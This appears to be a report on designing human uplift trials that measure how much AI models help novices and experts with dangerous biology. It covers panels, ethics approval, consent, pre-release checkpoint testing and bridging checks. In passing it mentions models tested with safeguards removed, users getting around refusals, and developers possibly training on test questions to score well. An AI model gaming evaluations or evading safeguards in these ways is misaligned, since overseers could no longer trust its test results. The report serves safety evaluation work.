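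Assigning the tasks would stop participants from holding some back. METR lists this among its options for future trials, along with shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay. It also considers having each developer work either always with AI or always without it. That would make developers less selective about tasks, but it would deter even more of them from taking part and reduce statistical power.

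Novices in a laboratory may be easier to keep than developers, because they have no established way of working with AI to give up. Dropout in the 2025 trial was similar in both arms, which is mildly reassuring. But the control participants in that trial became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, and a panel member who has heard this from a friend may be less willing to accept assignment to the control arm.

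### Panels of experts

Biosecurity researchers disagree about whether novices are the right people to test. The case for testing experts is that they will probably benefit from a better model first, since they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If so, trained people may have been getting useful help for months or years before a trial finds that beginners can complete a dangerous procedure. Some past attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

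Novices are worth testing because there are vastly more of them than experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 300 million would have about 300 such people, and probably none of them would have a doctorate in biology. Giving all of them a small chance of success could add more risk than improving the chances of a very rare expert. Which group adds more risk depends on how far a beginner can get with AI, which novice trials measure. A negative result for novices is weak evidence about experts, so a developer would need evidence on both. People with a bachelor's degree in biology may be a useful middle group because they have laboratory experience and are much easier to find than senior scientists.

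METR expects expert trials to be considerably harder to run. Teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and work with potentially dangerous applications needs closer oversight. Experts also vary more than novices. A researcher two years out of graduate school and a professor with 20 years in virology would both qualify, and in a small trial random assignment could easily put most of the senior people in one arm.

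A standing panel suits experts better than novices in one important way, because experts remain experts after a trial. The team can invite the same people again, as long as it has new tasks. It can also use the within-person design, which is most efficient when people differ greatly from one another. At a correlation of 0.7, the earlier example would need 32 people instead of 208.

Those 32 would still be expensive. If each worked for 40 hours with AI and 40 hours without it at $150 an hour, the rate METR originally paid its developers, their time would cost $384,000. Many would also be used to working with AI, so a team could face the same refusals that METR did. And 32 suitable virologists with two free weeks may be hard to find at any price, especially at short notice. A panel can agree on dates months ahead, but the experts are then committed to those dates even if the model is late.

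### Online participant pools

Companies already run large standing pools of participants for surveys and other work on a screen. One of them, Prolific, says it has over 200,000 verified participants in 45 countries and has supported more than 30,000 publications. These figures come from Prolific's *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* (2026), the summary of a talk promoting its services to AI developers. The summary gives no details of how Prolific verifies people.

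Even if the figures are accurate, such a pool is of little use for a laboratory trial. If the 200,000 people were spread evenly over 45 countries, each country would have about 4,400, and few of them would live near a particular laboratory and have eight weeks free.

For short tasks on a screen, an online pool could save a team most of the work of building its own panel. The main weakness is that people in the control arm could secretly use AI. This would be much harder to prevent than in Active Site's laboratory, because participants use their own computers at home, where researchers can't block a second device. Prolific also offers its participants for comparing AI models and for testing whether models can be made to misbehave. People who do this work regularly may be far more skilled with AI than the general public, so a team would have to ask about it and test for AI skill during screening.

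Persuasion trials are a better fit. A team could recruit the targets online and have a smaller group write the messages on supervised computers, with or without AI. It would then have to prevent cheating only among the writers.

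## Approving a protocol once and reusing it

A team with a full panel still can't start until several reviewers approve the trial. Approval was part of the months of preparation for Active Site's 2025 trial, and a team that needed new approval for every model would lose much of the time the panel saves. If a new review took six weeks, the turnaround time of a well-prepared laboratory trial would rise from 9 or 10 weeks to 15 or 16.

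With a reusable protocol, reviewers approve the trial once and agree in advance which models the team may use. Nobody appears to have published such a protocol for uplift trials, although the 2025 trial came close to having one.

### What each reviewer examines

An ethics board reviews the risks to participants, the consent form, pay and privacy. Active Site used Advarra, a commercial board, which approved the protocol and every later amendment. The Los Alamos pilot used the laboratory's own board. In laboratory work, the main worry is that a beginner will get hurt. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a task is safe only if no probable mistake can produce anything hazardous, and that someone should watch participants at all times.

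A biosafety committee examines the materials, the equipment and the building. In the United States, institutions must have one if they receive federal health research money for work with recombinant DNA. Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the 2025 trial took place, has a city ordinance that extends similar requirements to private laboratories. A new AI model gives this committee little new to review, provided participants can use only materials it has already approved.

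Someone also has to judge whether the trial could spread dangerous information. US ethics boards mostly don't consider this, because under federal rules they should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board could therefore properly approve a trial whose published results would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend an expert advisory board in addition to the ethics board. Active Site's board had to authorize publication, and according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* it also advised on the design. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on the board.

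Finally, if the team needs special access, such as a model without its usual safeguards, the developer's lawyers and security staff have to agree. They will want to settle who can see the model, who keeps the chat logs and what the researchers may publish. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can secure publishing rights, but how much a team can negotiate depends on how badly it needs the developer.

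These reviews can run at the same time, so approval takes as long as the slowest one. But if the biosafety committee asks for a different material, the ethics board may have to review the protocol again.

### The ethics route in the United States and Britain

The main US regulation on research with people, the Common Rule, covers research that a federal agency conducts or supports. It is part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Active Site's trial was privately funded, so it probably didn't need approval under the rule. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a formal review even where the law doesn't require one, because it helps establish that the research is legitimate.

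For a trial that follows the Common Rule, the route has up to four steps:

1. The institution decides whether the project is research at all, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A developer could argue that a private test of its own product is not, which would be a poor reason to skip review of a laboratory trial.
2. It checks whether the project is exempt. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance and whose responses the researchers collect in speech, writing or recordings.
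3. If the project is not exempt but involves minimal risk and fits a published list of categories, one experienced board member can approve it. This is expedited review. That member can't reject a project, which only the full board can do.
4. Everything else goes to a meeting of the full board.

The benign interventions must be brief, harmless and painless, among other conditions. Fresno State's *Federal Regulations & Policy for Research Subjects* gives playing an online game as one example. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, explains that the exemption is for research where a board's review would add little protection. A ten-minute persuasion experiment on a harmless topic could qualify. Two months of questions about dangerous viruses would probably not count as brief, though the study might still get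 expedited review. Eight weeks of laboratory work by beginners would probably go to the full board, and if that board meets once a month, requests wait an average of about two weeks for the next meeting.

Once a board has approved a trial, the team must get approval for any change before making it, unless the change removes an immediate danger to participants. One reviewer can approve a minor change. Federally funded trials at several US sites generally have to use a single board, so a second laboratory doesn't need its own ethics review. But each laboratory's biosafety arrangements still need a local check, and a British site would need its own ethics approval.

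Britain has no direct equivalent of the Common Rule for all publicly funded research. National Health Service (NHS) committees review studies that involve its patients, and one committee's opinion covers all NHS sites. An uplift trial with healthy volunteers would more likely go to a university's committee, which sets its own procedures, or to a private one. A reusable protocol could still copy the NHS system's approach to changes, in which researchers need a committee's opinion for substantial changes to a study but can usually make minor ones without it. In the United States, a reviewer has to approve even minor changes first.

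Many AI researchers have little practice with ethics review. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) examined papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Of those that collected data from people, about 26% reported an independent ethics review, with 54% at one conference and 10% at the other. A language model did the counting, and some teams may have had a review without reporting it. Still, the first application will probably go slowly for a developer whose staff have never dealt with an ethics board.

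### Which changes need a new review

Describing the model broadly in a protocol can reduce the number of changes that need approval. Participants in the AI arm of Active Site's trial could use the leading models of three developers rather than a fixed list, and they had access to GPT-5 on the day it came out. The paper doesn't report whether adding GPT-5 required an amendment. The trial is the best precedent for replacing a model quickly, though the team added GPT-5 to a set of models and did not have to test it separately.

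With a narrower description, the team would have to ask the board each time. The table shows how some common changes are likely to be handled under the Common Rule. Boards differ, so a team should get its own board to agree to a similar list when the board first approves the protocol.

| Change | Likely route |
|---|---|
| A new model within limits that the protocol already sets | A notice to the board |
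| New dates or slightly more participants | Minor amendment, approved by one reviewer |
| An interface that also records voice or video | Amendment with a new consent form |
| A new task with equally safe materials | Amendment, plus a biosafety check |
| More hazardous materials | Full ethics and biosafety review |
| Participants under 18 | Full review, probably as a new application |
| A model beyond the agreed limits | Full review, plus a new assessment by the expert advisers |

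Some boards are starting to review AI research in stages. In August 2025, the University of Washington introduced guidance for medical research with AI. Its board reviews one stage of a system's development at a time, and researchers need a new application or an amendment for each further stage. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, propose a similar approach because traditional boards struggle to keep up with AI systems that developers revise repeatedly. Neither was written for uplift trials, in which the AI system is usually finished and researchers measure the people using it. But a board that already accepts amendments for a medical AI system's next stage may also be willing to accept them for adding a new chatbot to an uplift trial.

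### A draft of a reusable protocol

The fixed part of the protocol would contain everything that has to stay the same for results to be comparable:

- The task, including the materials, the hours and the safety training.
- The scoring, including the standard for success and how the team keeps scorers from knowing who used AI.
- The control arm. A list of permitted websites would soon be out of date, so the protocol should state a rule, such as "internet search with all AI features blocked."
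- The analysis plan, with the main comparison, the sample size and the significance level.
- The stopping rules. An injury would pause the trial, for example, and so would a model that repeatedly gave participants unsafe instructions. The rules should also say whether early results can end the trial, because a team that tests at the 5% level five times as data come in has about a 14% chance of a false alarm.

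For each new model, the team would then only need to fill in a short form with the exact version, settings, interface, safeguards, dates and what happens to participants' data. A form also helps prevent simple mistakes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that in the trial by SecureBio and Scale AI, the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for one task.

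The exact version matters because developers can change a model without telling anyone. A researcher working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had started refusing many more requests and the study team could no longer get the earlier version. The form should therefore include the developer's promise to keep the version fixed until the trial ends. The trial team could also send the model the same 50 questions every morning and look for sudden changes in the answers.

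The approval would lapse, and the team would have to go back to the reviewers, in any of these cases:

- The developer puts the model in a higher category of biological risk than any model already admitted.
- The model's score on an agreed test of laboratory troubleshooting exceeds a set limit.
- The model can do something new outside the chat window, such as operating equipment or ordering materials.
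- The developer has removed a safeguard that earlier models had.
- A year has passed, or someone has been seriously hurt.

The limit on test scores is the weakest of these. Once models answer nearly every test question correctly, a much more capable model can score only slightly higher. The expert advisers should therefore be able to send a model back whatever its score. The ethics board is less suited to that decision, because most of the danger a more capable model adds is to people outside the trial.

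Deciding so much in advance can lock in errors. Active Site had to correct two of its standards after the 2025 trial began. If a team had built those errors into a reusable protocol, it would have had to repeat them in every trial or correct them and lose the comparison with earlier trials. It makes sense to run a protocol once in full before asking anyone to approve it for repeated use.

### One model admitted and one sent back

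Suppose reviewers approve a protocol in January for models that score up to 70 out of 100 on a troubleshooting test, and the best model so far has scored 62.

In March a developer offers a new model that scores 66. Like earlier models, it reads text and photographs. It has the same safeguards, and the developer has kept it in the same risk category. The team fills in the form on Monday, one of the expert advisers checks the score and the safeguards on Tuesday, and the team notifies the ethics board on Wednesday. Participants start the following Monday. Setting up access takes most of the first week anyway, so approval adds almost nothing to the turnaround time.

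In May another developer offers a model that scores 81, which the developer itself rates in a higher risk category. The approval does not cover it. The expert advisers want to know whether participants could leave with dangerous knowledge that the task doesn't require. The ethics board asks whether the consent form still describes the risks accurately. In response, the team has staff monitor the chats live and allows access only in the laboratory. The next full meeting is three weeks away and the changes take another week, so the results arrive after 13 or 14 weeks instead of nine or ten.

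A quick answer matters most for the second model, but a reusable protocol helps least there. Raising the limit to 90 would solve the problem only by removing the check. A better solution is for the reviewers to promise, when they first approve the protocol, to meet within five working days if a model exceeds a limit. That would cut the delay in this example from four weeks to about two. The team would probably have to pay for this promise, because board members have other work.

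### What medicine did before and during Covid-19

Researchers face a similar problem in epidemics, when they have to start quickly but don't know in advance which disease they will face. Medical institutions have tried both preparing approval in advance and reviewing studies very quickly once approval is needed.

The clearest case of advance approval is a protocol for studying patients in outbreaks, which the World Health Organization developed with ISARIC, an international network of researchers. It covered severe infections, including ones nobody had discovered yet. A British ethics committee approved it in 2013. Researchers activated it for Covid-19 on 17 January 2020, two weeks before Britain confirmed its first cases, and had enrolled about 20,000 patients by 19 April. But they only observed patients and collected samples, and did not decide anyone's treatment, so the committee was agreeing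 in advance to fairly modest risks.

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19, was just as fast without that preparation. Its organizers drafted the protocol on 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. On 16 June, 89 days after that first enrollment, they announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among the sickest patients. The trial compared about 2,100 people who received the drug with about 4,300 who did not.

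RECOVERY had no protocol before the epidemic, and its organizers used amendments to add further treatments. So although people sometimes cite the trial as a success for approval in advance, it is better evidence that reviewers can work in days when they give a trial priority. It also helped that the country's chief medical officers urged hospitals to take part, and that a single health service already had research staff in its hospitals and records that showed who had died. The first drugs had been in use for years, so doctors knew their main risks. The organizers kept the forms short and measured one simple outcome, whether a patient was alive after 28 days.

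Few of these conditions hold for an uplift trial. RECOVERY's patients were already in hospital, while a laboratory has to recruit participants and keep them for eight weeks. A new AI model also lacks an old steroid's record of safe use. Reviewers hurried in 2020 because people were dying, but a product launch is not an emergency, and the developer could usually delay it. The developer also has money at stake, which is a reason for reviewers to keep their independence even if they agree to meet quickly.

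Speed also did not guarantee useful trials. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration later estimated that only about 5% of the treatment arms in Covid-19 trials were both randomized and large enough to give a clear answer. Most of the others had also passed review. An ethics board can approve a safe, quick trial with 40 people that is too small to be of much use, so the reusable protocol should set a minimum sample size.

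The ISARIC protocol set out what researchers would do to patients without specifying the disease. An uplift protocol could similarly set out what participants will do and allow the model to vary within limits. Reviewers accepted this approach for an observational study, but they may be harder to persuade when a laboratory gives beginners a powerful model.

### Shared tasks and ready-made registrations

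Several teams could use the same protocol if they also shared tasks. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed common task libraries that a group of organizations would contribute to. This is still only a proposal, but one interviewee expected "huge economies of scale." Romero-Severson and colleagues think that finding a task that is both realistic and hard enough would take an immense investment in testing candidates on volunteers. With a shared library, a second laboratory could skip that work, and its biosafety committee could start from the first committee's assessment.

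A shared task is more likely to leak, and leaks can bias a trial in either direction. If control participants find the answers, AI looks less useful than it is. If the answers get into a model's training data, AI looks more useful than it would be on a task that wasn't in that data. After participants in the Scale AI trial found questions online, the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of the two public sets. For the other, where participants could find only a few questions, the researchers asked them not to look at the answers.

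Laboratory tasks are less easily spoiled by disclosure, because someone who has read the procedure still has to carry it out. But a library of tasks chosen for their relevance to biological weapons would show which skills matter. The organizers could publish general descriptions and give the details only to laboratories they have checked. Paskov and colleagues describe this kind of tiered access for reporting results, and it would suit the tasks as well.

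Tasks can also become too easy. If 80% of the control arm succeeds, uplift can't exceed 20 percentage points however good the model is. The Los Alamos team found its task too easy for people without AI, and suggested making a task harder by limiting the time, leaving out some materials or mislabeling samples. That could leave more room for uplift, but the results wouldn't be comparable with earlier ones. A library could handle this by replacing one task at a time, so that each trial shares most of its tasks with the one before.

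Most of a trial's public registration could also be prepared in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for researchers to register the full protocol before they begin, keep a public history of its versions, and record any departures from it as they happen. It lists registration templates for AI studies as future work. SPIRIT-AI, a guideline for planning clinical trials of AI, is a partial model from medicine. It calls for researchers to state in advance how they will handle updates to the system. An uplift trial team could register the fixed part once, then add the form for each new model before the first participant in that model's trial starts.

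A template saves perhaps a few days of writing. More importantly, it prevents anyone from adjusting the main comparison to suit a particular model. Testing many models still raises the risk of a false positive. If a team uses the same protocol on six models that have no effect, each with its own control arm, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is about 26% at the 5% level (1 − 0.95⁶) and 3% at the 0.5% level. The team should therefore state in the registration how many models it expects to test and how it will treat a single positive result.

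### Consenting to a model that doesn't exist yet

The main ethical objection to a reusable protocol is that participants can't give informed consent to using a model that nobody can yet describe. Someone who signs a consent form in January might use a model in June whose abilities and faults were unknown, even to its developer, when they signed.

US rules let people give "broad consent" to future research, but guidance from Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College explains that this covers only storing and reusing their private information or biological samples. A team could use broad consent to reanalyze old chat logs, but not to enroll people in a new experiment.

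Two-stage consent partly answers the objection, because panel members decide whether to join a particular trial only when the team can tell them which model it will use. The objection still applies to people who get a new model halfway through their trial, as the AI arm did in 2025, and to people testing a model whose name the developer wants to keep secret.

A defender of the protocol could argue that the model adds little to participants' risk. A participant is more likely to be hurt by a broken flask than by a chatbot, and millions of people try new models on release day without signing a consent form. This is a good argument for tasks on a screen, but it is less convincing in a laboratory, where a beginner might follow a model's bad advice about a chemical and the team may have asked the developer to switch off safeguards that the public version has.

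It is better for the consent form to describe the limits on the model than the model itself. The form could read: "You may use an AI model that has not been released yet. It will come from one of the companies listed below. Experts will have checked that it stays within the limits described here. We will tell you if the model changes, and you can leave at any time and keep your pay for the time you have worked." Under the University of Washington's similar guidance, consent forms should state whether the AI system is fixed or changes over time, warn that its outputs may change, and explain the safeguards. Researchers should also consider asking for consent again if a change could affect someone's decision to continue. In a laboratory trial, that would take a few minutes at the start of a session.

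People may refuse to take part even when the risks are limited. McKee points out that many may not want to support the development of new AI systems at all. Others might help one company but not another, so the form should list the companies. Anyone who objects to one of them has to say so before random assignment, because the two arms would no longer be comparable if people could refuse after learning that they were in the AI arm.

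McKee also warns that confidentiality agreements may deter participants from reporting risks, even when the agreements allow it, because the legal language frightens people. A participant who sees an unreleased model give dangerous advice should not have to worry about losing their bonus for reporting it. The protocol could require a plain sentence above the signature stating that participants may always report a safety concern to the ethics board, with a contact name and telephone number.

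## Testing a model before its release

A team with a standing panel and an approved protocol could start a trial within days of getting a model. To have a result by launch day, it usually needs the model before then. Developers save checkpoints throughout a model's training, so they can give researchers one of these versions weeks before the release. However, the released model may differ from the version participants used.

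### Anthropic's 2025 trial

In May 2025, Anthropic described such a trial in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The trial tested whether Claude helps people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Those with Claude had its extended thinking mode and research tools, but no advice on how to use them. Two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

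The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports the uplift as 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. All participants made critical errors. Before the trial, Anthropic had concluded that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 was below that limit but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. It released Opus 4 with those safeguards as a precaution, and Sonnet 4 without them.

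With groups this small, both ratios are uncertain. Anthropic gives margins of 13 points each for the control and Opus 4 scores, and 11 points for Sonnet 4. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence intervals for the ratios are about 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. Only the Opus 4 interval includes 2.8, which would fit Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently. If the margins are standard errors, both intervals are much wider, and the trial could not have ruled out a ratio of 2.8 for either model.

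Anthropic also set an upper threshold for significant additional risk, which was a ratio of at least five or a difference of at least 80 percentage points. But the control average was 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only four and a difference of 75 points. Because no model could have crossed that threshold, a team should check its thresholds against the control scores it expects.

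The trial has other limits. Anthropic calls it controlled but does not mention random assignment. Anthropic also considers written plans a much weaker guide to real-world risk than was assumed in the threshold analysis. The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier checkpoint, which Anthropic thinks was probably less capable than the released model.

### Choosing the version

A developer can choose which checkpoint to test by counting back from the planned launch. A written trial like Anthropic's might take two to three weeks, if setting up access takes a few days and grading takes one to two weeks, so a developer could run it on a nearly finished model. A laboratory trial that takes ten weeks needs a much earlier version. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, so a ten-week trial would have had to start by 19 March to finish before the release. That was four weeks before Anthropic released Opus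 4.7, and a usable version of Opus 4.8 may not have existed yet.

The schedule should also leave time to act on the result. If a trial ends the day before launch and finds substantial uplift, the developer has to either delay the launch or release the model anyway.

The next choice is whether to remove the safeguards. Anthropic gives trusted testers a version without them so that its trials come closer to measuring the most the model can do. A trial with the safeguards on estimates how much help ordinary users would get, including those who find ways around a refusal. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute asks developers for both versions and the ability to switch safeguards on and off.

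If a team can test only one version, the one without safeguards is the more cautious choice, but its results do not always set an upper limit for the final model. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks in 2025, the final versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 outscored the versions without safeguards that the company had tested. Later training had apparently raised the models' scores by more than any refusals lowered them.

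Tools can matter as much as the model. People with a plain chat window may get less help than people whose model can search the literature, run code or work on its own for hours. Participants should have every tool the developer plans to release, and ideally any that outsiders could easily add. The AI Security Institute suggests testing again after a developer adds major features, such as web search, or when outsiders find new ways to get better results from a model.

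Finally, the developer has to keep the checkpoint running unchanged until the last participant finishes. For a laboratory trial, this means supporting it for more than eight weeks, though the developer's own staff may have stopped using it. The developer should then keep a copy at least until researchers have compared it with the released model.

### What developers have tested since

Few developers have published trials of this kind. *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI developers, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. OpenAI published a study with 100 participants in January 2024, but it tested GPT-4, which had already been public for ten months.

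Amazon has since published by far the largest pre-release trial, the 527-person study of attack plans that Gupta and colleagues describe. The trial found material uplift in radiological planning, so Amazon updated its content filter and added training data aimed at the kinds of help the model had given. It deployed the model more widely only after follow-up testing with the same criteria found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A developer that wants to respond this way has to leave time for two rounds of testing, because fixing the model makes the first trial's results out of date.

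Anthropic's system cards show a less regular pattern:

| Model | System card | Trials with people | People using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Planning the acquisition of a weapon | 8 to 10 per group |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Creative biology, virology protocol | 10 in the virology trial |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Virology protocol, catastrophic scenarios | 12 and 10 |
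| Opus 5 | July 2026 | None | None |

The virology trials asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure in 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. According to Anthropic, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. No one produced a protocol that would have worked. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the average had been below 1.8.

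People using Mythos Preview also did significantly better than people using internet search alone, although the control arm had only six people. A comparison of 12 people with six has slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, which is large by most standards.

The results for older models show how hard it is to compare separate trials. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than people using its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful for this task, but the Opus 4.5 group could also spread its 16 hours over four days, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. With ten people in each group, chance could also explain the difference.

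In the other Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists tried to devise plans for a biological catastrophe. Graders judged the results to be consistent with those of earlier models. Anthropic describes no control arm, so this comparison is useful but does not measure uplift over internet search.

For Opus 5, Anthropic used only automated tests, because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Claude Mythos 5. Skipping a trial is reasonable when a stronger model has already been through one, but the automated tests did not show that Opus 5 was weaker. It matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5 overall, and scored 0.59 on virology questions with images, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5.

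Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 above Opus 5 partly because of a small experiment in which AI models had 24 hours to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 completed the task in its only run. Opus 5 had two runs and produced 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. The experiment used an early checkpoint of Opus 5, so Anthropic decided not to run human trials partly because of results from a version it did not release. Three runs are also too few to show which model would help people more.

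### When the released model is different

Training after a trial can make a model more capable, but it can also make it refuse more requests or give less detailed answers. The developer may add a filter in the last week before launch, or connect the model to new tools. For a misuse trial, the concern is that the model becomes more capable after the trial has given a reassuring result.

A difference between the tested model and the released one matters more when the trial result was close to the limit. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people using Opus 4 scored 63% and would have reached the limit, a ratio of 2.8, at 70%. A modest improvement in the model after the trial could therefore have changed the conclusion for Opus 4. People using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, which left a margin of 28 points to allow for the testing of an earlier checkpoint.

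A team can look for such differences with a bridging check, which compares the tested and released versions on the same tasks. Anthropic did a form of this check for Mythos Preview. The human trials took longer than automated tests, so they used an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic compared the two versions on automated tests to confirm that their relevant abilities were similar. But it reports only the highest score across versions for each test, so outsiders cannot see how similar the two were.

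Anthropic's results also suggest that a bridging check can miss differences that matter to people using the models. On two long automated virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, barely ahead of Opus 4.6 at 0.79 and 0.91. A check based only on those tasks would have shown little difference between the models, yet the protocols of people using Opus 4.6 had about 50% more critical failures. Mythos Preview had a larger lead on virology questions with images, scoring 0.57 against 0.48. A good check therefore needs several kinds of task, including some on which neither version scores close to perfect.

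No developer appears to have published a standard procedure. One could work as follows:

1. Before the trial, the team chooses the tasks and decides how large an improvement it would accept without repeating the trial.
2. When the final model is ready, the team runs both versions on every task several times, with the same tools and settings. Repetition matters because answers vary. On one set of biology questions in 2025, Sonnet 4 scored 0.37 on average, but 0.74 if only the best of 30 attempts counted.
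3. The team gives both versions real questions from the trial's chat logs, and experts grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
4. The team accepts the old result only if the whole confidence interval for the improvement lies below the agreed limit.

Real questions from novices are important because novices write worse prompts than benchmark designers do. The AI Security Institute similarly suggests using recorded prompts from inexperienced users to make automated tests more realistic. Recorded prompts work best as the opening question of a conversation, because later questions depend on the model's answers.

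Suppose the team would accept an improvement of up to five percentage points, and the final model scores two points higher. If one version is right and the other wrong on 20% of questions, a check with 400 questions gives a 95% interval from about −2.4 to +6.4 points. The model doesn't pass because the interval extends above five points. With 1,000 questions, the interval runs from about −0.8 to +4.8, and the model passes. A computer can run and score that many questions in a day or two, while finding another 168 participants would take far longer.

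The limit is hard to set because nobody knows how many points of uplift correspond to five points on a test. The team has to rely on judgment and set a low limit when the trial result was close to a threshold. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models, but it says that how similar a proxy must be to the later model is an open scientific question.

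A team should repeat the trial, or at least not apply its result to the released model, if any of these is true:

- The improvement could exceed the agreed limit.
- The released model has tools that participants did not have and that could help with the task.
- The developer has removed or weakened a safeguard that was active in the trial.
- Both versions score so close to the maximum that the check could not detect an improvement.

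If there is no time to repeat the trial before launch, the developer can treat the model as though it provides uplift. It could release the model with stricter safeguards, run the trial afterward, and relax the safeguards if the result is reassuring. Anthropic did something close to this with Opus 4.

### Changes during a trial

A model can also change while people are using it. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered this a problem with little precedent in other fields, since drug manufacturers do not change a pill halfway through a trial without telling anyone. One researcher warned that if the model changes unnoticed during a three-month study, the researchers are "comparing apples and oranges."

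How much a model update during a trial distorts the results depends on which participants receive it. If all participants receive it at the same time, the trial can still give a fair estimate of the effect of having access over that period, but the estimate will combine the effects of different versions. Suppose uplift is 15 percentage points with the original model and five points after an update that makes it refuse more. If half of the participants finish before the update and half start after it, the estimate will be about ten points, which is wrong for both versions.

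If a developer updates a model during a trial and the update reaches only some participants, people in the same arm are effectively using different products. Comparing two models also becomes unfair if only one of them changes.

The practitioners want developers to promise to keep the version fixed and to label it clearly. The label has to cover more than the model, because developers can change the hidden instructions it receives, its safety filters or its connected tools, and users will then get different answers from the same model. Researchers could get access to fixed versions through a secure system, so developers would not have to release them publicly.

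*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that anyone repeating a study of a closed model has to rely on the original study's logs, prompts and records of settings. A team should therefore store the version label with every answer. If the model changes despite the developer's promise, the team can see which participants the change affected.

A pre-release checkpoint may be easier to keep fixed than a public model, because no customers are waiting for improvements. But the developer might still have to repair a serious security flaw. The agreement should specify which repairs are allowed and require the developer to report them the same day.

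### Getting access, and enough time

Independent testers depend on developers for early access. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before deployment under agreements with companies. In August 2024, its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 lists tests with CAISI in which experts probed the model for dangerous abilities. Such tests are much easier to arrange than a trial in which dozens of outside participants use an unreleased model.

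The AI Security Institute describes a three-tier testing system, which it calls a work in progress. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they raise concerns, experts spend another one to two weeks examining the model by hand. The institute considers its most intensive tests only if those results are also concerning. These tests take several weeks and can include human uplift trials.

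Running automated tests first saves effort on models that turn out to be unremarkable, but it leaves the slowest test, the human uplift trial, until last. The trial might not start until two to four weeks after the institute gets the model, when the developer may already be ready to launch. A team that expects a large jump in capability should start the human trial at the same time as the automated tests, even though the trial will sometimes prove unnecessary.

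The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, suggests at least 20 business days as adequate time for most evaluations. These four weeks would be enough for a written trial with quick grading, but they are only half the time participants in Active Site's trial spent in the laboratory.

Testers can make better use of a short testing period by preparing for it. The AI Security Institute writes and reviews its experiments and a draft of its report before it gets the model. Researchers running an uplift trial could do the same, leaving blanks in the draft only for the results.

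Developers and testers are both concerned about secrecy. The AI Security Institute uses code names for companies and for each round of tests, and limits access to named staff. It also wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, because a developer that saw the questions could, deliberately or not, train a model to do well on them. Keeping tests out of the developer's logs is harder in an uplift trial, because the research team needs the chat logs and the developer's computers process every message. The team could keep the logs on its own system and have the developer delete its copies.

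In a human trial, many more people see the unreleased model. A plain interface that hides its name makes leaks less damaging. If the trial compares two models, hiding the names also keeps participants from trying harder because they know they have the newer one.

### Who can publish the result

Some of the evidence from these trials may never become public. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, nine had been published and four were under review, but researchers did not expect to publish the other three because of commercial or security concerns. Published accounts can also omit basic details. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a long planning exercise.

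Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. Anthropic keeps some sensitive thresholds and results private, though it shares its full assessment with outside testing partners. But the number of participants, the time they had, the model version they used and the size of the effect would rarely help an attacker. A contract could guarantee the researchers' right to publish these facts and let the developer ask an independent expert to remove dangerous details within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

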